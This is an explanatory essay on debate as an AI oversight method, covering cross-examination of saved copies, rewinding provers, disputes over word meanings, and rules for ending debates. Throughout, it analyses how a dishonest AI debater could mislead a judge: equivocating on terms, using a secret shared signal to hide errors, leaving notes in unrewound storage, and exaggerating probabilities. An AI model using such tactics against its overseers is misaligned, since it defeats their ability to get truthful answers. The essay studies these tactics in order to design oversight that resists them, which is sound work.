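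Complexity theorists have also studied hiding parts of a debate from one side. Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz analysed debates in which the prover cannot see some or all of the other side's messages. Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit Barnes and Christiano with the NEXP extension and formalise questions to independent copies in their own model. In their basic protocol, the judge's work grows with the memory that the computation uses, which is exactly what makes a huge state expensive. (*Debate is efficient with your time* uses "cross-examination" for something else, in which one debater carries out a computation and the other points to an alleged error.)

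### What the honest debater has to know

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* compares safety proposals by the problems they could solve in theory. It treats such results as lower bounds that assume optimal play. Optimal play is a strong assumption for cross-examination. Barnes and Christiano later stressed that the NEXP result, like the original theorem, needs debaters with unlimited computing power.

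The honest debater also has to know where the copy's record goes wrong. Asking about every bit would take exponentially long, so Barnes and colleagues assumed that each debater knows everything the other knows, because they are copies of the same model. A commenter doubted this, arguing that two copies of a person racing to solve different puzzles would each concentrate on their own and learn little about the other's. The reply was that the debaters could share their internal activations as well as their weights, like two outputs of one model, though nobody in the exchange was sure this would work.

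Barnes and colleagues also worried that the game might have no stable equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change. A debater has to be predictable to its own copies but would like to be unpredictable to its opponent, which is also a copy. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players. Teammates cannot coordinate in secret, and they lose if they make different moves. A team that always plays rock loses to paper. In the ordinary game the solution is to play at random, but two teammates who each choose at random will match only a third of the time. So every strategy seems to have a reply that beats it, and AI systems trained on such a game might never stop changing their behaviour.

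Teammates can coordinate without talking if they share a random signal. The lecture notes *Computational Game Solving (2021)* suggest using a common clock to seed a random number generator, so that both players draw the same plan. This wouldn't help if the other team could also read the clock, so the signal would have to be secret. A secret signal might make the game stable, but it would also help a dishonest debater. In the map example, the debater could use it to choose among a huge number of almost correct colourings, each with one mistake on a different border. All the copies would agree with one another, and the opponent would not know which border to ask about.

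So the NEXP result requires the honest debater to be able to predict the dishonest one, and it is unclear how designers could ensure that. *AISI's Computational Complexity Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes cross-examination as one of several debate protocols that are all insufficient in some way. One open problem it lists is how to add cross-examination to prover-estimator debate, a newer protocol in which one AI system makes claims and another estimates how likely they are to be true.

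In practice, cross-examination may be useful even for problems much easier than the hardest ones in NEXP. Many ambiguities can be resolved with one or two questions, and the honest debater can find out how the copies answer by asking them. In 2021 Barnes told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that saved copies had made the debate mechanism feel "a lot more promising", because they force a debater to tell a consistent story.

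### Substitutes for people

The OpenAI team tested this on human debaters, whom they couldn't copy. Their simplest substitute was good-faith backtracking, which means replaying a debate after a surprising answer about meaning. If the players reach the end without going back again, each debater must have predicted every answer they wanted to use, which has the same effect as fixing the answers in advance. In a later version, the opponent could return to the point where the disputed term first appeared and change both their answers and their choice of branch. Debaters were also supposed to tell each other beforehand how they would answer, to avoid backtracking too often. In the worst case, the replays could still take exponentially long.

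Barnes and colleagues relied on good faith here because they only wanted to imitate a mechanism that would not need it in AI systems. They also proposed a version for teams of two that needs less trust. Suppose Alice and Alan play against Bob and Bella. Alan and Bella leave the room while Alice and Bob debate and write notes, hidden from the judge, on what they mean. If Alice thinks Bob has changed the meaning of something he said in round two, she can challenge him. Bella then reads the debate and the notes up to round two and answers the same question as Bob. Alan reads the whole debate and guesses which of the two answers is Bella's. If he guesses correctly, Alice's team wins.

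The team had not tried this when they published it, and readers quickly found problems:

- **Spurious challenges.** Alan can guess correctly half the time without knowing anything. A team with a 20% chance of winning would therefore do better to challenge an innocent answer, even if a wrong guess lost the game.
- **Leaks.** A challenge lets Alan read everything that has happened so far. Alice could use it to pass him information that Bella doesn't get. If each game allowed only one challenge, a dishonest team might also use it early, just so that the honest team couldn't.
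- **Matching answers.** The rules did not cover what happens if Bob and Bella give the same answer, or answers that differ only in style.

One commenter suggested that Alice ask a yes-or-no question and win if Bob and Bella disagree. This removes the blind guess, but Alice could then ask something so obscure that two honest teammates might well disagree. Bob and Bella could also agree to say "yes" to everything, although the referee could counter this by randomly reversing the question for one of them.

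Another commenter pointed out that yes-or-no questions miss some kinds of cheating. In a game where Alice has to guess Bob's secret word, Bob could switch words whenever she gets close, always choosing one that fits his earlier answers. A yes-or-no question would often fail to catch him, but if Bella has to name the word from Bob's early notes, Bob has to write down a word and stick to it.

Barnes and Christiano described a simpler version in December 2020. In it, Bella sees the debate only up to the original statement and answers the question herself. There is no challenge to win, Alan has nothing to guess, and Bob has a good reason to write clear notes. An honest Bob could still lose if Bella misread them. Copies of one AI system should misread each other less, since they share more than a page of notes.

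### Rewinding without an honest opponent

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) also restores saved states, but without an opponent. A weak verifier can return one powerful AI system, the prover, to any earlier moment and continue from there. Debate needs one of the two debaters to be truthful, whereas here the prover may be lying, with unlimited computing power, and there is no second system to point it out.

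The verifier wants to check the result of a long computation that repeatedly consults an oracle, such as a human judge. The protocol works roughly as follows:

1. The prover runs the computation and fixes a long record of it, including every answer that the oracle supposedly gave. It writes the record in an error-correcting code but doesn't send it.
2. Whenever the verifier wants to read part of the record, it rewinds the prover to the moment just after the prover fixed it. The prover's answer therefore can't depend on the verifier's other questions.
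3. The verifier uses a few of these readings to check that the record is a valid computation leading to the claimed result.
4. The verifier picks some of the supposed oracle answers at random and asks the real oracle the same questions.

In cross-examination, the verifier relies on the honest debater's knowledge to find an invalid step. Here, an error-correcting code spreads the invalid step over much of the record, so the verifier can find it by checking a few random places. The code can't expose a false oracle answer this way, so the proof needs the computation to be *robust*, meaning that its result stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. A prover who wants a wrong result then has to falsify more than that fraction, and the verifier needs only about 1.8/ε random checks. If ε is 10%, 18 checks have at most a 15% chance of missing every false answer.

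For robust computations, Guan and colleagues prove that an honest prover always succeeds and a dishonest one succeeds at most a third of the time. Repetition can make that rate as low as needed. The verifier has to process a description of the computation once. After that, its work depends on ε and the length of the input and output, but hardly at all on the length of the computation.

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with an oracle that guesses a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. The computation took a majority vote over as many as 67 million guesses, and the verifier typically consulted the oracle fewer than 100 times. They acknowledge that this is more a demonstration than a realistic test. They had chosen images for which the vote was robust, and the verifier could have estimated a simple majority by sampling, without a prover.

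They also prove that rewindable provers are as powerful as several provers that cannot communicate, a model that theorists already knew could reach NEXP. This supports cross-examination, since one system questioned from a saved state can stand in for several isolated ones. The proof fails if the prover has any storage that the verifier does not rewind, and cross-examination must have the same weakness. If a debater can write to a file or a website, it can leave a note about how the debate is going, and its earlier copies can read the note when they are questioned.

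The protocol would help less with the iceberg. Its verifier's questions have only one meaning because they ask for symbols at numbered positions in a record, but somebody would first have to turn the argument about displacement into a computation with such a record. The argument also isn't robust, because it depends on a single phrase, and changing the judge's answer about that phrase can change the conclusion.

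### When both debaters are consistent

Two debaters are asked how many planets orbit the Sun. One says eight and the other says nine. Each debater questions the other's copies ten times. The first debater's copies always leave out Pluto and the second's always include it, so neither debater has equivocated, and both have counted correctly.

Cross-examination still helps here because it quickly shows that the debaters disagree about the word "planet" and not about what is in the solar system. But the word comes from the question, and the debaters' copies can only report what the debaters meant by it. To choose between eight and nine, the judge needs to know what the questioner meant by "planet" or why they wanted the number.

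## Avoiding dependence on the disputed term

The debater who counted eight planets and the one who counted nine agree on all the facts about the solar system. They could tell the judge this and describe what orbits the Sun without using the word "planet", so the judge would not have to decide whether Pluto is a planet.

Other questions are harder to restate. Suppose an AI system proposes to clear the algae from a city's reservoir with a new chemical, and the water company asks, "Is this plan safe?" The company will go ahead if the answer is yes, so it can't do without the word "safe" as easily as an astronomer can do without "planet". A method for keeping definitions out of debates should also work for questions like this, because people will often want advice on plans they cannot assess themselves.

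### Asking someone outside the debate

The OpenAI team's question-definer kept arguments about a puzzle's wording out of the debate. The debaters had to accept the definer's replies, which could only be about the wording.

One puzzle used by Barnes and colleagues is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. In the usual simplified treatment, the level stays the same. But the air has weight, so a pedantic debater could argue for a tiny change. A definer who had read other puzzles from the same book would know to settle this by saying "ignore the weight of the air".

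The team needed a definer because of how it tested debate. It wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, so each puzzle had to have one clearly right answer. While preparing dishonest arguments for several promising puzzles, the team noticed that the wording allowed a reasonable case for a different answer. If a judge had accepted that case, the team would have counted it as a failure of debate, even though the cause was the puzzle's ambiguous wording. Barnes and Christiano thought even a long explanation of each puzzle might leave some ambiguity. Outside an experiment, the person asking can often explain or reword the question, which is a good reason to call these disputes an artefact of the experiment.

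The definer had no authority over the meaning of phrases that the debaters themselves introduced, such as "the displacement due to the iceberg", so the team still needed cross-examination for those.

A manager at the water company could act as the definer and say that "safe" means nobody who drinks the water falls ill. That would stop the debaters from arguing about the fish. But suppose the debate then shows that the chemical has a 2% chance of giving a few hundred people a mild stomach upset, and that leaving the algae alone would be riskier. The manager had not thought of this and might now prefer a different definition. A definer can take the debate's findings into account only by seeing the debate, which makes them as open to manipulation as the judge.

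### Choosing the better answer

Asking the judge which answer is better, instead of which claim is true, also lets debaters sidestep a badly worded question. If the question is whether the King of France is bald, a debater can answer that France has no king. The judge can prefer this answer to "yes" or "no" without deciding whether those answers are false or merely confused.

Similarly, "eight, or nine if you count Pluto" is better than just "eight" or "nine". But "it depends what you mean" can sound more careful than any definite answer, so debaters might learn to say it about everything. Irving and colleagues foresaw a similar problem with "I don't know", and wanted judges to reward that answer only if the debater could successfully argue that the ignorance was justified. A debater who says "it depends" should likewise have to give the possible meanings and the answer under each.

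A debater asked about the reservoir could answer that the chemical will clear the algae in a week, with a 2% chance of making some people ill. This is more useful than "yes" or "no", and it is close to what Barnes and Christiano want from AI systems in general. They think a system that recommends a plan because of its predicted consequences should also report those consequences. But no answer can list every consequence of a plan. A debater who mentions the illness but leaves out the fish has already taken a view on what safety covers, and an opponent who objects to the omission is disputing that view.

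Dishonest debaters can also win by exaggerating probabilities. Barnes and Christiano imagine one who says that something is 99.99% likely when the honest answer is 98%. If the judge prefers whoever gave the higher probability to what turns out to be true, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. They therefore propose a scoring rule that heavily punishes confident mistakes. Under a logarithmic rule, for example, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points on the honest one when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, an average loss of about 0.09 points.

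That works for "nobody will fall ill within a month", which is either true or false, but not for "the plan is safe" until someone has decided what would make that true. If both debaters agree on the 2% risk, but one says "go ahead" and the other says "don't", a judge who picks the better answer is still deciding how much risk the city should take, which is the same decision as whether to call the plan "safe".

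### Following an argument without knowing its words

The free-functor example shows how a judge might check an argument without knowing its words. Irving and colleagues set it in a debate about a proof that runs to thousands of pages, in a field of mathematics that the judge has never studied. Alice says that a particular lemma is the first mistake. Bob replies that it follows trivially from an earlier theorem, and they continue until they disagree about one small step:

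1. The free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor.
2. Forgetful functors are unique.
3. Left adjoints are unique.
4. Therefore, the free functor from sets to groups is unique.

Alice accepts the first three lines and rejects the fourth. A judge who knows basic mathematics can see that the fourth follows from the first three, so Bob wins. Alice can't switch to rejecting line 2, because she began by saying that the first mistake was in line 4.

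Irving and colleagues expected readers to be uneasy about this, and had doubts of their own. They did not know whether people are good at checking statements that contain words they don't understand, or whether a debater could slip in a step that looks logical but is flawed.

Their own example shows how that could happen, because "unique" is ambiguous. Mathematicians who call left adjoints unique mean that any two left adjoints of the same functor are interchangeable, but not necessarily identical. If "unique" has this meaning in line 3 but means "there is exactly one" in line 4, the conclusion does not follow. Alice would be right to reject it, but the judge wouldn't know why. The problem also arises outside mathematics. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines an argument that a future AI system trained by debate would be safe to use.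 One possible failure it lists is equivocation between subclaims, which a judge who sees only the ends of the branches might not notice.

Even when every word keeps its meaning, this method checks only whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Someone might argue that any chemical that passes the national drinking-water test is safe at the tested dose, that this chemical has passed, and that it is therefore safe at that dose. The conclusion follows, and would still follow if a nonsense word replaced "safe". But the opponent will accept the reasoning and dispute the first premise, perhaps because the test ignores long-term effects, and no one can judge that premise without knowing what "safe" means.

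Irving and colleagues accept that the method suits concepts people can apply mechanically, and that much human reasoning relies on concepts nobody can formalise. They separately discuss another risk of familiar words, which psychologists call belief bias. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and a judge may well have opinions about chemicals in drinking water but is unlikely to have any about free functors.

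### Banning the word

If a word is causing trouble, the judge could forbid both debaters to use it and see whether they still disagree. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls this the method of elimination. He proposed it for arguments between people, mostly philosophers, and applying it to AI debate is an extrapolation. In his terms, a dispute is verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some word means. The test for this has three steps:

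1. Ban the word.
2. Look for a sentence without it that the parties still disagree about, where this disagreement is part of the original one and is not itself verbal.
3. If there is such a sentence, the original dispute was at least partly about the world, or there is a real dispute close by. If there isn't, the dispute was verbal, unless the language has simply run out of words for stating it.

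Chalmers uses the dispute over whether Pluto is a planet as an example. Without using the word "planet", the debaters can agree that Pluto orbits the Sun, that it is round, and that it shares its part of the solar system with many other objects. They have nothing left to disagree about concerning Pluto itself, so the dispute was verbal. They might still disagree about whether astronomers should respect tradition, but Chalmers does not count this, because it affects whether Pluto is a planet only by affecting what "planet" means. By contrast, people who disagree about whether O.J. Simpson was a murderer can drop the word "murderer" and still disagree about what he did.

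Avoiding the disputed term has an advantage over a definition subdebate because nobody has to define anything. Chalmers quotes the narrator of *Moby Dick*, who insists that the whale is a fish but notes that, unlike other fish, it has lungs and warm blood. The narrator and a biologist could agree on every fact about whales even if neither could give a good definition of "fish".

Banning the disputed term would also stop the dishonest debater in the iceberg puzzle. Without the phrase "the iceberg's displacement", the debater would have to say whether the ice alone or the ice and air together take up more room below the waterline, and the argument fails either way.

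The replacements take up space, which is a problem when an argument has to fit into 250 characters. For disputes about what something is, Chalmers has a shorter version that gives each side's definition its own label, such as "planet₁" and "planet₂". The parties then use only these labels and never the original word. The 2020 debate rules already let a debater label text in a similar way, by attaching a number to it and using the number from then on. The judge could trust that the number always referred to the same text, though the text itself might be ambiguous. If it is, Chalmers's remedy is to repeat the procedure on the new words.

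Chalmers assumes that the parties are reasonable, but a dishonest debater isn't. A debater who is losing an argument about the reservoir might say, "We only disagree about the word 'safe'." The honest debater can answer with one sentence that they still dispute, such as "Nobody will fall ill from the treated water." It is harder to deal with a debater who loses on every restated claim and then insists that the plan is unsafe in some way that no other word can express. This is usually a bluff, but Chalmers thinks that a few words, including the moral "ought", can't be replaced with more basic ones.

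The reservoir debate may well end in a dispute over the word "safe". If the debaters can't use the word, they can still argue about how likely people are to fall ill, how ill they would get, and what the algae would do if the company didn't go ahead. Debate is best at questions like these, and settling them may be all the company needs. If the debaters agree on all the answers but still disagree about whether the company should go ahead, their disagreement is about values, and restating it in other words won't remove it.

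The company also doesn't get a yes-or-no answer, which matters if other people's rules or agreements depend on the word. Chalmers gives laws and contracts as examples where a question can be about a word and still have serious consequences. If the law allows only "safe" chemicals in reservoirs, the company's lawyers need a ruling on whether a chemical counts as "safe", however well the company has described the risks.

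### Blocking the questions that people get wrong

All this assumes the judge can assess the restated claims. On some subjects people make the same mistakes whatever the wording, and Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block the kinds of claim that people tend to get wrong. Their outline, which is about an AI agent doing research inside an AI company, also excludes questions that involve value judgements. But evaluative words are hard to keep out, and debaters would still argue over, for example, whether an action is "the right next action" for answering a research question. "Right" is easier to handle there than "safe" is for the reservoir, because the research question supplies the goal.

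Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, turns blocking into a rule. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob chooses a test that rejects some of the questions that could be put to the judge, and he can replace the judge's answer to any rejected question with any answer he likes. But his test may reject at most a small fraction ε of all questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors in that fraction of the judge's answers.

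Suppose ε is 1% and only one question in 200 is about safety. Bob can then reject every question about safety, which effectively bans the word. Alice can establish the facts about the chemical, but when she asks the judge whether those facts make the plan safe, Bob supplies the answer. She would lose even if the plan were harmless. This mistake is at least cautious, but the same rule would also work against her if she were arguing that a dangerous plan was unsafe.

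A comment on Irving's post raises a similar worry, using the example of whether a given computer program will ever stop. Bob could reject every question relevant to one program, because those questions are a tiny fraction of the questions about all programs. Likewise, he could reject everything about this particular reservoir.

The fraction also depends on which questions Irving counts. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally encounter, but trained debaters might ask strange questions that fall mostly within that 1%. Wei Dai, commenting on the post, asked how anyone could choose ε when many questions have no known answers to check against. Irving replied that researchers could sometimes get more accurate answers from larger teams with more expertise and time. Otherwise they could raise ε until debate stopped being useful and then lower it a little, which he admitted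 "isn't amazing".

"Is this plan safe?" may be one of the questions to block. Irving has pointed out that many organisations plan to use methods like debate to supervise automated safety research, and that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes. Alice could instead ask the judge narrower questions, such as whether the treated water stays below a legal limit. Someone would still have to decide whether the answers show that the plan is safe, and an optimistic judge could get that wrong too.

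## Whether disputes about meaning come to an end

A debater who may challenge any word never runs out of challenges, because every definition consists of more words. Suppose the debaters accept the water company's definition of "safe", which is that nobody who drinks the water falls ill. A debater who is losing can then ask whether a headache counts as falling ill. If the other debater says that an illness is anything that needs treatment, the losing debater can ask whether an aspirin is treatment.

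A dispute about meaning can go on forever if each definition brings in a new word that also needs defining. Definitions can also be circular, as when "ill" means "not well" and "well" means "not ill". Other disputes would eventually reach words that nobody wants to challenge, but only after the judge has run out of time. A limit on the number of rounds stops all of these disputes, but it doesn't ensure that the verdict is right.

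### Paying to continue

Barnes and Christiano found that debates could loop even when nobody was arguing about words. If chance decides which debater chooses the question for the next round, a dishonest debater can ask the same question again on every turn, and the debate may never reach anything the judge understands. Suppose each repetition sends the debate back to the start, and the honest debater needs ten choices in a row to reach a claim the judge can check. With a fair coin, reaching that claim takes 2,046 rounds on average.

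The remedy, called recursion payments, was to make debaters give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate goes. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to do this. If neither is, the debate ends. If only one is, that debater chooses the next question. If both are, one of them is picked at random to choose it.

Suppose that winning is worth 1 point, losing is worth nothing, and each choice carries a penalty of 0.05 points. Twenty penalties cancel out a win, so a debater who plans to take more than 20 would do better to take none and lose. The same is true of the other side, so two sensible debaters would not plan on more than 40 penalized rounds between them.

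But that bound applies to debaters' plans, and people don't always stick to their plans. A debater who has already given up points 20 times can't get them back, and may think it worth giving up another 0.05 for a good chance of winning 1. The opponent may think the same. Designers could make the bound a firm limit by letting each debater do this at most 20 times.

Payments also discourage honest challenges. An honest debater should make the 0.05 payment only if the next round will raise their expected score by more than that. If it takes four payments to settle what "ill" means, settling it has to raise their expected score by more than 0.2. A smaller payment would help, but if it were 0.01, each debater could make 100 of them.

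### How nested subdebates multiply

When a subdebate about a word decides the whole game, nesting subdebates adds few rounds. A main debate of 10 rounds that moves through three nested subdebates of 3 rounds each lasts at most 19 rounds. Debates take much longer when subdebates return to the main argument, because every round can have its own subdebate.

Suppose the main debate still has 10 rounds, each subdebate has 3, and someone challenges one word in every round. The 10 main rounds lead to 30 rounds of subdebate, those lead to 90 rounds about the words in the definitions, and those lead to 270 more. If nesting stops at three levels, the total is 10 × (1 + 3 + 9 + 27) = 400 rounds.

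| Levels of nesting | Rounds at the deepest level | Total rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 30 | 40 |
| 2 | 90 | 130 |
| 3 | 270 | 400 |
| 4 | 810 | 1,210 |
| 5 | 2,430 | 3,640 |

Each extra level of nesting roughly triples the length, so length grows exponentially with depth. A judge who needs five minutes for each round would spend 33 hours on three levels and about 300 hours on five.

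Limiting the number of challenges works better than limiting the depth. Every subdebate starts with a challenge and adds three rounds, so the debate lasts 10 rounds plus three for each challenge, however deep the subdebates go. If each debater is allowed 20 challenges, the debate lasts at most 130 rounds. A ruling should also hold for the rest of the debate, so that nobody can challenge "ill" twice. The number of rounds the debaters need then depends on how many new words the definitions introduce.

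### Ranking the words

Definitions must come to an end if every word has a whole-number rank and each definition uses only words of lower rank than the word it defines. Rank 0 is for words that the judge accepts without a definition. A chain of challenges that starts from a word of rank 5 can then contain at most five definitions, because the rank falls every time and can't go below 0.

Arithmetic meets this condition easily. A prime is a number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. One number is divisible by another if it is a multiple of the other, and multiplication is repeated addition. If the judge can add, "prime" has rank 3.

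Logicians have a similar requirement for new terms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) calls eliminability. Any sentence containing the new term must have an equivalent sentence without it. Another requirement, conservativeness, is that a definition should not let anyone prove something new about the rest of the world, such as that Mercury is larger than Venus.

Debate judges would need to enforce conservativeness too. A dishonest debater might define "the effective dose" as the dose that kills all the algae and harms nobody. Even if every word in this definition has a low rank, the debater can now talk about "the effective dose" as if there were one. Logicians deal with this by requiring proof that exactly one thing fits the description before anyone gives it a name.

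A definition can also mention the word it defines and still be harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of powers. Any number to the power 0 is 1, and to find a higher power, you take the power below it and multiply by the number once more. So 2³ is 2² × 2, 2² is 2¹ × 2, and 2¹ is 2⁰ × 2, which gives 8. The definition of "power" uses powers, but the exponent falls at each step. (If the exponent is a billion, the judge will still run out of time.)

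### Where ordinary words stop

Nobody has found a ranking of this kind for a whole natural language. In *Primitive Concepts*, Chalmers lists several proposals for the bottom level, and they differ a great deal. Rudolf Carnap tried to use only one concept, remembered similarity between experiences. The cognitive scientist Roger Schank had 11 for actions alone, including "ingest" and "propel", and Anna Wierzbicka has more than 60. Bertrand Russell thought that definitions must eventually lead to words that people can learn only when someone points to an example. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, nothing in the logic of pointing supports this view, and Wittgenstein criticised it severely.

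Chalmers thinks many words have no clear definition in more basic terms. But he thinks that if people keep applying his method of elimination, either the dispute disappears or they reach what he calls bedrock, a real disagreement that nobody can state in more basic words. For example, two people might agree about everything in a mouse's brain and behaviour and still disagree about whether the mouse is conscious. Asking instead whether it has experiences wouldn't make the disagreement any clearer. His other candidates for bedrock include some uses of "ought", "exists" and "not", along with words for position and order in time.

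This only partly helps debate. The definitions end, but they may end in a word the judge can't apply, such as "ought" in "the company ought to accept a 2% risk". The ranking condition requires bottom words that the judge accepts, and "ought" may be the most disputed word in the debate.

A dishonest debater could also avoid explaining a word by claiming too early to have reached bedrock. The judge may not be able to tell, since Chalmers has no foolproof way to recognise bedrock, and philosophers disagree about whether "free" and "know" are bedrock.

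There may also be no bedrock. A holist, in Chalmers's sense, thinks that words form a web in which no place is a better stopping point than any other. You could explain "conscious" partly in terms of "see", or "see" partly in terms of "conscious". Chalmers finds holism less plausible than the view that there is bedrock, but admits that he can't refute it. If holists are right, a determined debater could keep explaining words in terms of other words forever.

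A debate needs a ranking only for the words that come up in it, and its definitions need only be good enough for the question being debated. Philosophers call such a definition an explication. It keeps the uses of a word that matter for some purpose and stipulates the rest. The water company could take "ill" to mean "sees a doctor within a week", which would be useless to a historian of medicine but might be good enough for a question about a reservoir. So English as a whole probably doesn't meet the ranking condition, but the vocabulary of a single debate could, as long as someone has the authority to say that a word is clear enough. The judge might still accept a term that only looks clear, as "between 5 and 10" does at first.

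### Circles that settle and circles that don't

A ranking rules out circular definitions, which is sometimes stricter than necessary. Suppose the debaters agree to define a safe chemical as one that a responsible agency has approved, and a responsible agency as one that has approved only safe chemicals. There is only one agency, and it has approved only the chemical for the reservoir. If the judge assumes the chemical is safe, the agency is responsible, and so the chemical is safe. Assuming the chemical isn't safe is equally consistent, because the agency then isn't responsible. The debater who gets the judge to start from the assumption that favors their side therefore wins. But the definitions still imply that a chemical no agency has approved is not safe, whatever the judge assumes.

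The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an even more troublesome example. Let "G" apply to Socrates, to Plato if Plato is G, to Aristotle if Aristotle is not G, and to nobody else. Socrates is definitely G. Plato is like the chemical, since either assumption about him confirms itself. But assuming that Aristotle is G implies that he isn't, and assuming that he isn't implies that he is. In a debate that applied the definition once per round, the verdict on Aristotle would change every round, and the winner would depend on whether the number of rounds was odd or even.

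Some logicians treat a circular definition as a rule for improving a guess. You guess which things the word applies to, apply the definition using that guess, and repeat with the result. Suppose that chemical A belongs on a list if A or B is already on it, that B belongs there if neither is, and that nothing else does. If the list starts empty, the first revision adds B, the second replaces B with A, and later revisions change nothing. Any starting list contains only A after two revisions.

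In *Finite Circular Definitions*, Gupta calls a circular definition finite if, in any given setting, there is some number of revisions after which every starting guess has begun to repeat. The guess may then stay the same, as the list does, or keep alternating, as the verdict on Aristotle does. He proves that there is no general method for telling which circular definitions are finite, even among those that are only about whole numbers.

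The proof constructs a circular definition for each mathematical statement. Its revisions start from nothing and collect the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on until they include one that encodes a proof of the statement, then go back to nothing and start again. The revisions therefore repeat if the statement has a proof, and otherwise go on collecting numbers forever. A method that could always determine whether the revisions repeat could also determine which statements have proofs, and logicians know that no such method exists.

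So a debate protocol can't simply screen out the bad circular definitions. But the judge only needs an answer for the case in dispute. A protocol could ban circular definitions unless the debater who proposes one shows that it settles that case within a few revisions, starting from each side's preferred verdict. The definition of "safe" would fail this test for the reservoir, because the two starting points never lead to the same answer.

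### Arguments about the rules

Debaters can also argue about whether a challenge was legitimate. One may complain that asking about headaches is nit-picking, and the other may reply that the rules allow it. They can then argue about how to decide what the rules allow. In *Metadialogues*, Krabbe (2002) calls a dialogue about another dialogue a metadialogue, and asks what stops people from holding metadialogues about metadialogues.

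In one of his examples, the International Whaling Commission met in Japan in 2002 to discuss whaling, but instead argued about whether Iceland could become a full member, and then about whether to vote on that. By the end, the Japanese and American delegates were shouting "Yes" and "No" at each other. The dispute in Plato's *Protagoras* is more civilised. Socrates asks Protagoras for shorter answers, and Protagoras asks who decides how short. They bargain and eventually agree to take turns asking questions, with the audience as umpire.

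Krabbe proposes rules for such disputes. Whoever objects to a move must argue that it was not allowed. If the objector wins, the speaker withdraws the move and pays the costs of the metadialogue. If the objector loses, the move stands and the objector pays. The same rules apply at every higher level. Krabbe notes that a debater can avoid losing by opening another level just before the loss becomes apparent, and his only advice to anyone facing such an opponent is to leave.

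Recursion payments deal with that trick because a debater has to give up points before continuing, rather than after losing. But they also take points from debaters whose challenges turn out to be right, which Krabbe's rules avoid. A refundable deposit might solve both problems. The debater would deposit points when making a challenge and get them back if it succeeded. A debater who kept opening new levels would soon have no points left to deposit.

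The other solution is to set a top level at which nobody can raise further objections. Krabbe thought this "may work for machines" but seemed dogmatic for people. It seems reasonable in AI debate, where the designers write the rules in advance and the judge has to apply them. Melchior (2024) analyses a more general form of the problem, the claim that people can't use argument to agree on what counts as a rational argument, because they would need that agreement before they started. A debate protocol can avoid this by giving the judge instructions that the debaters can't change.

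Questions about meaning need not reach the top level. The philosopher Charles Hamblin treated accusations of equivocation as points of order, like complaints about speaking time. Krabbe instead keeps disputes about meaning and ambiguity in the original discussion, and reserves metadialogues for moves that should never have been made. Krabbe's approach suits debate better because it makes "What do you mean by 'ill'?" an ordinary question rather than an accusation of breaking a rule.

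### When the debate has to stop

A limit on rounds does not hurt an honest debater whose argument is short enough. A simple argument for this comes from an online discussion of debate. Suppose the right answer has a finite argument tree, and the judge can check every claim at the bottom. An honest debater who speaks first states the answer and the subclaims that support it. The opponent has to concede or dispute one of them, which brings the debate a step closer to the bottom. Eventually the opponent has nothing left to dispute, and the honest debater wins. Ranked definitions would help keep the tree finite by stopping challenges to words from adding endless branches.

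The argument assumes that the opponent has to attack the honest debater's tree. Another participant imagined an opponent who claims that 2 + 2 = 5, "because 2 + 3 is 6, and 2 + 2 must be 1 less". Asked which step of the honest argument is wrong, the opponent says, "I don't know, but something must be", and asks to discuss their own argument instead. If they can keep adding steps of the same kind, the debate never reaches the mistake. The 2020 rules would allow this, because the dishonest debater may choose which objection to pursue. The first participant suggested exploring both sides' arguments in parallel, which only doubles the work. In a dispute about words, both sides would then have to defend their own definitions.

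The tree also has to fit within any limit on rounds, and for many questions it won't. In that case a debater should be able to plead justified ignorance. To show how a debate could test this plea, Irving and colleagues imagine a 100-move debate about who would win a long game with perfect play. Alice says that 100 moves are too few to find out. She and Bob then play the game, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, her excuse was bad; otherwise, she has justified her ignorance.

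A game can contain very long lines of play that don't matter. Irving and colleagues point out that professional games of Go rarely last more than 400 moves, although games of more than 10⁴⁷ moves are possible. Disputes about the meaning of most words are probably similar. Anyone can question the meaning of "ill" for ever, but few of those questions affect what the water company should do.

So a debater who says there isn't time to define "ill" should have to show that the definition matters. Bob could reply that the treated water would cause fewer headaches, stomach upsets and hospital visits than the algae, so treating the water is safer under every definition Alice has offered. If he is right, the judge can decide without choosing a definition. If the definitions lead to different answers, Alice should have to give the answer under each, as with any other answer of "it depends".

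Irving and colleagues point out that designers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance too often. Designers might not notice if Alice should admit ignorance but Bob can't win by pointing this out. Disputes about words encourage needless pleas of ignorance, because a sceptic can ask for another definition on any subject.

A forum post from 2026 suggests a way to agree on a stopping point in advance. In its example, two debaters disagree about whether a submarine design would stay watertight at a depth of one kilometre. The judge trusts a computer simulation, but running it in nanometre detail would take ten thousand years. So each debater names a level of detail beyond which their answer will not change. One says that every simulation finer than a centimetre will show the submarine to be watertight. The other says that every simulation finer than a millimetre will show a leak. The judge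 uses the finer level, a millimetre, at which at least one debater must be wrong.

Debaters could do something similar with vague words. If one debater says the answer won't change once the definition of "ill" specifies how bad the symptoms are, and the other says it must also specify how long they last, the judge can use a definition that specifies both. This doesn't work for ambiguous words. "The ice alone" is not a more precise version of "the ice and the air together", and no finer definition combines them, so the judge still has to choose one meaning or let the speaker choose.

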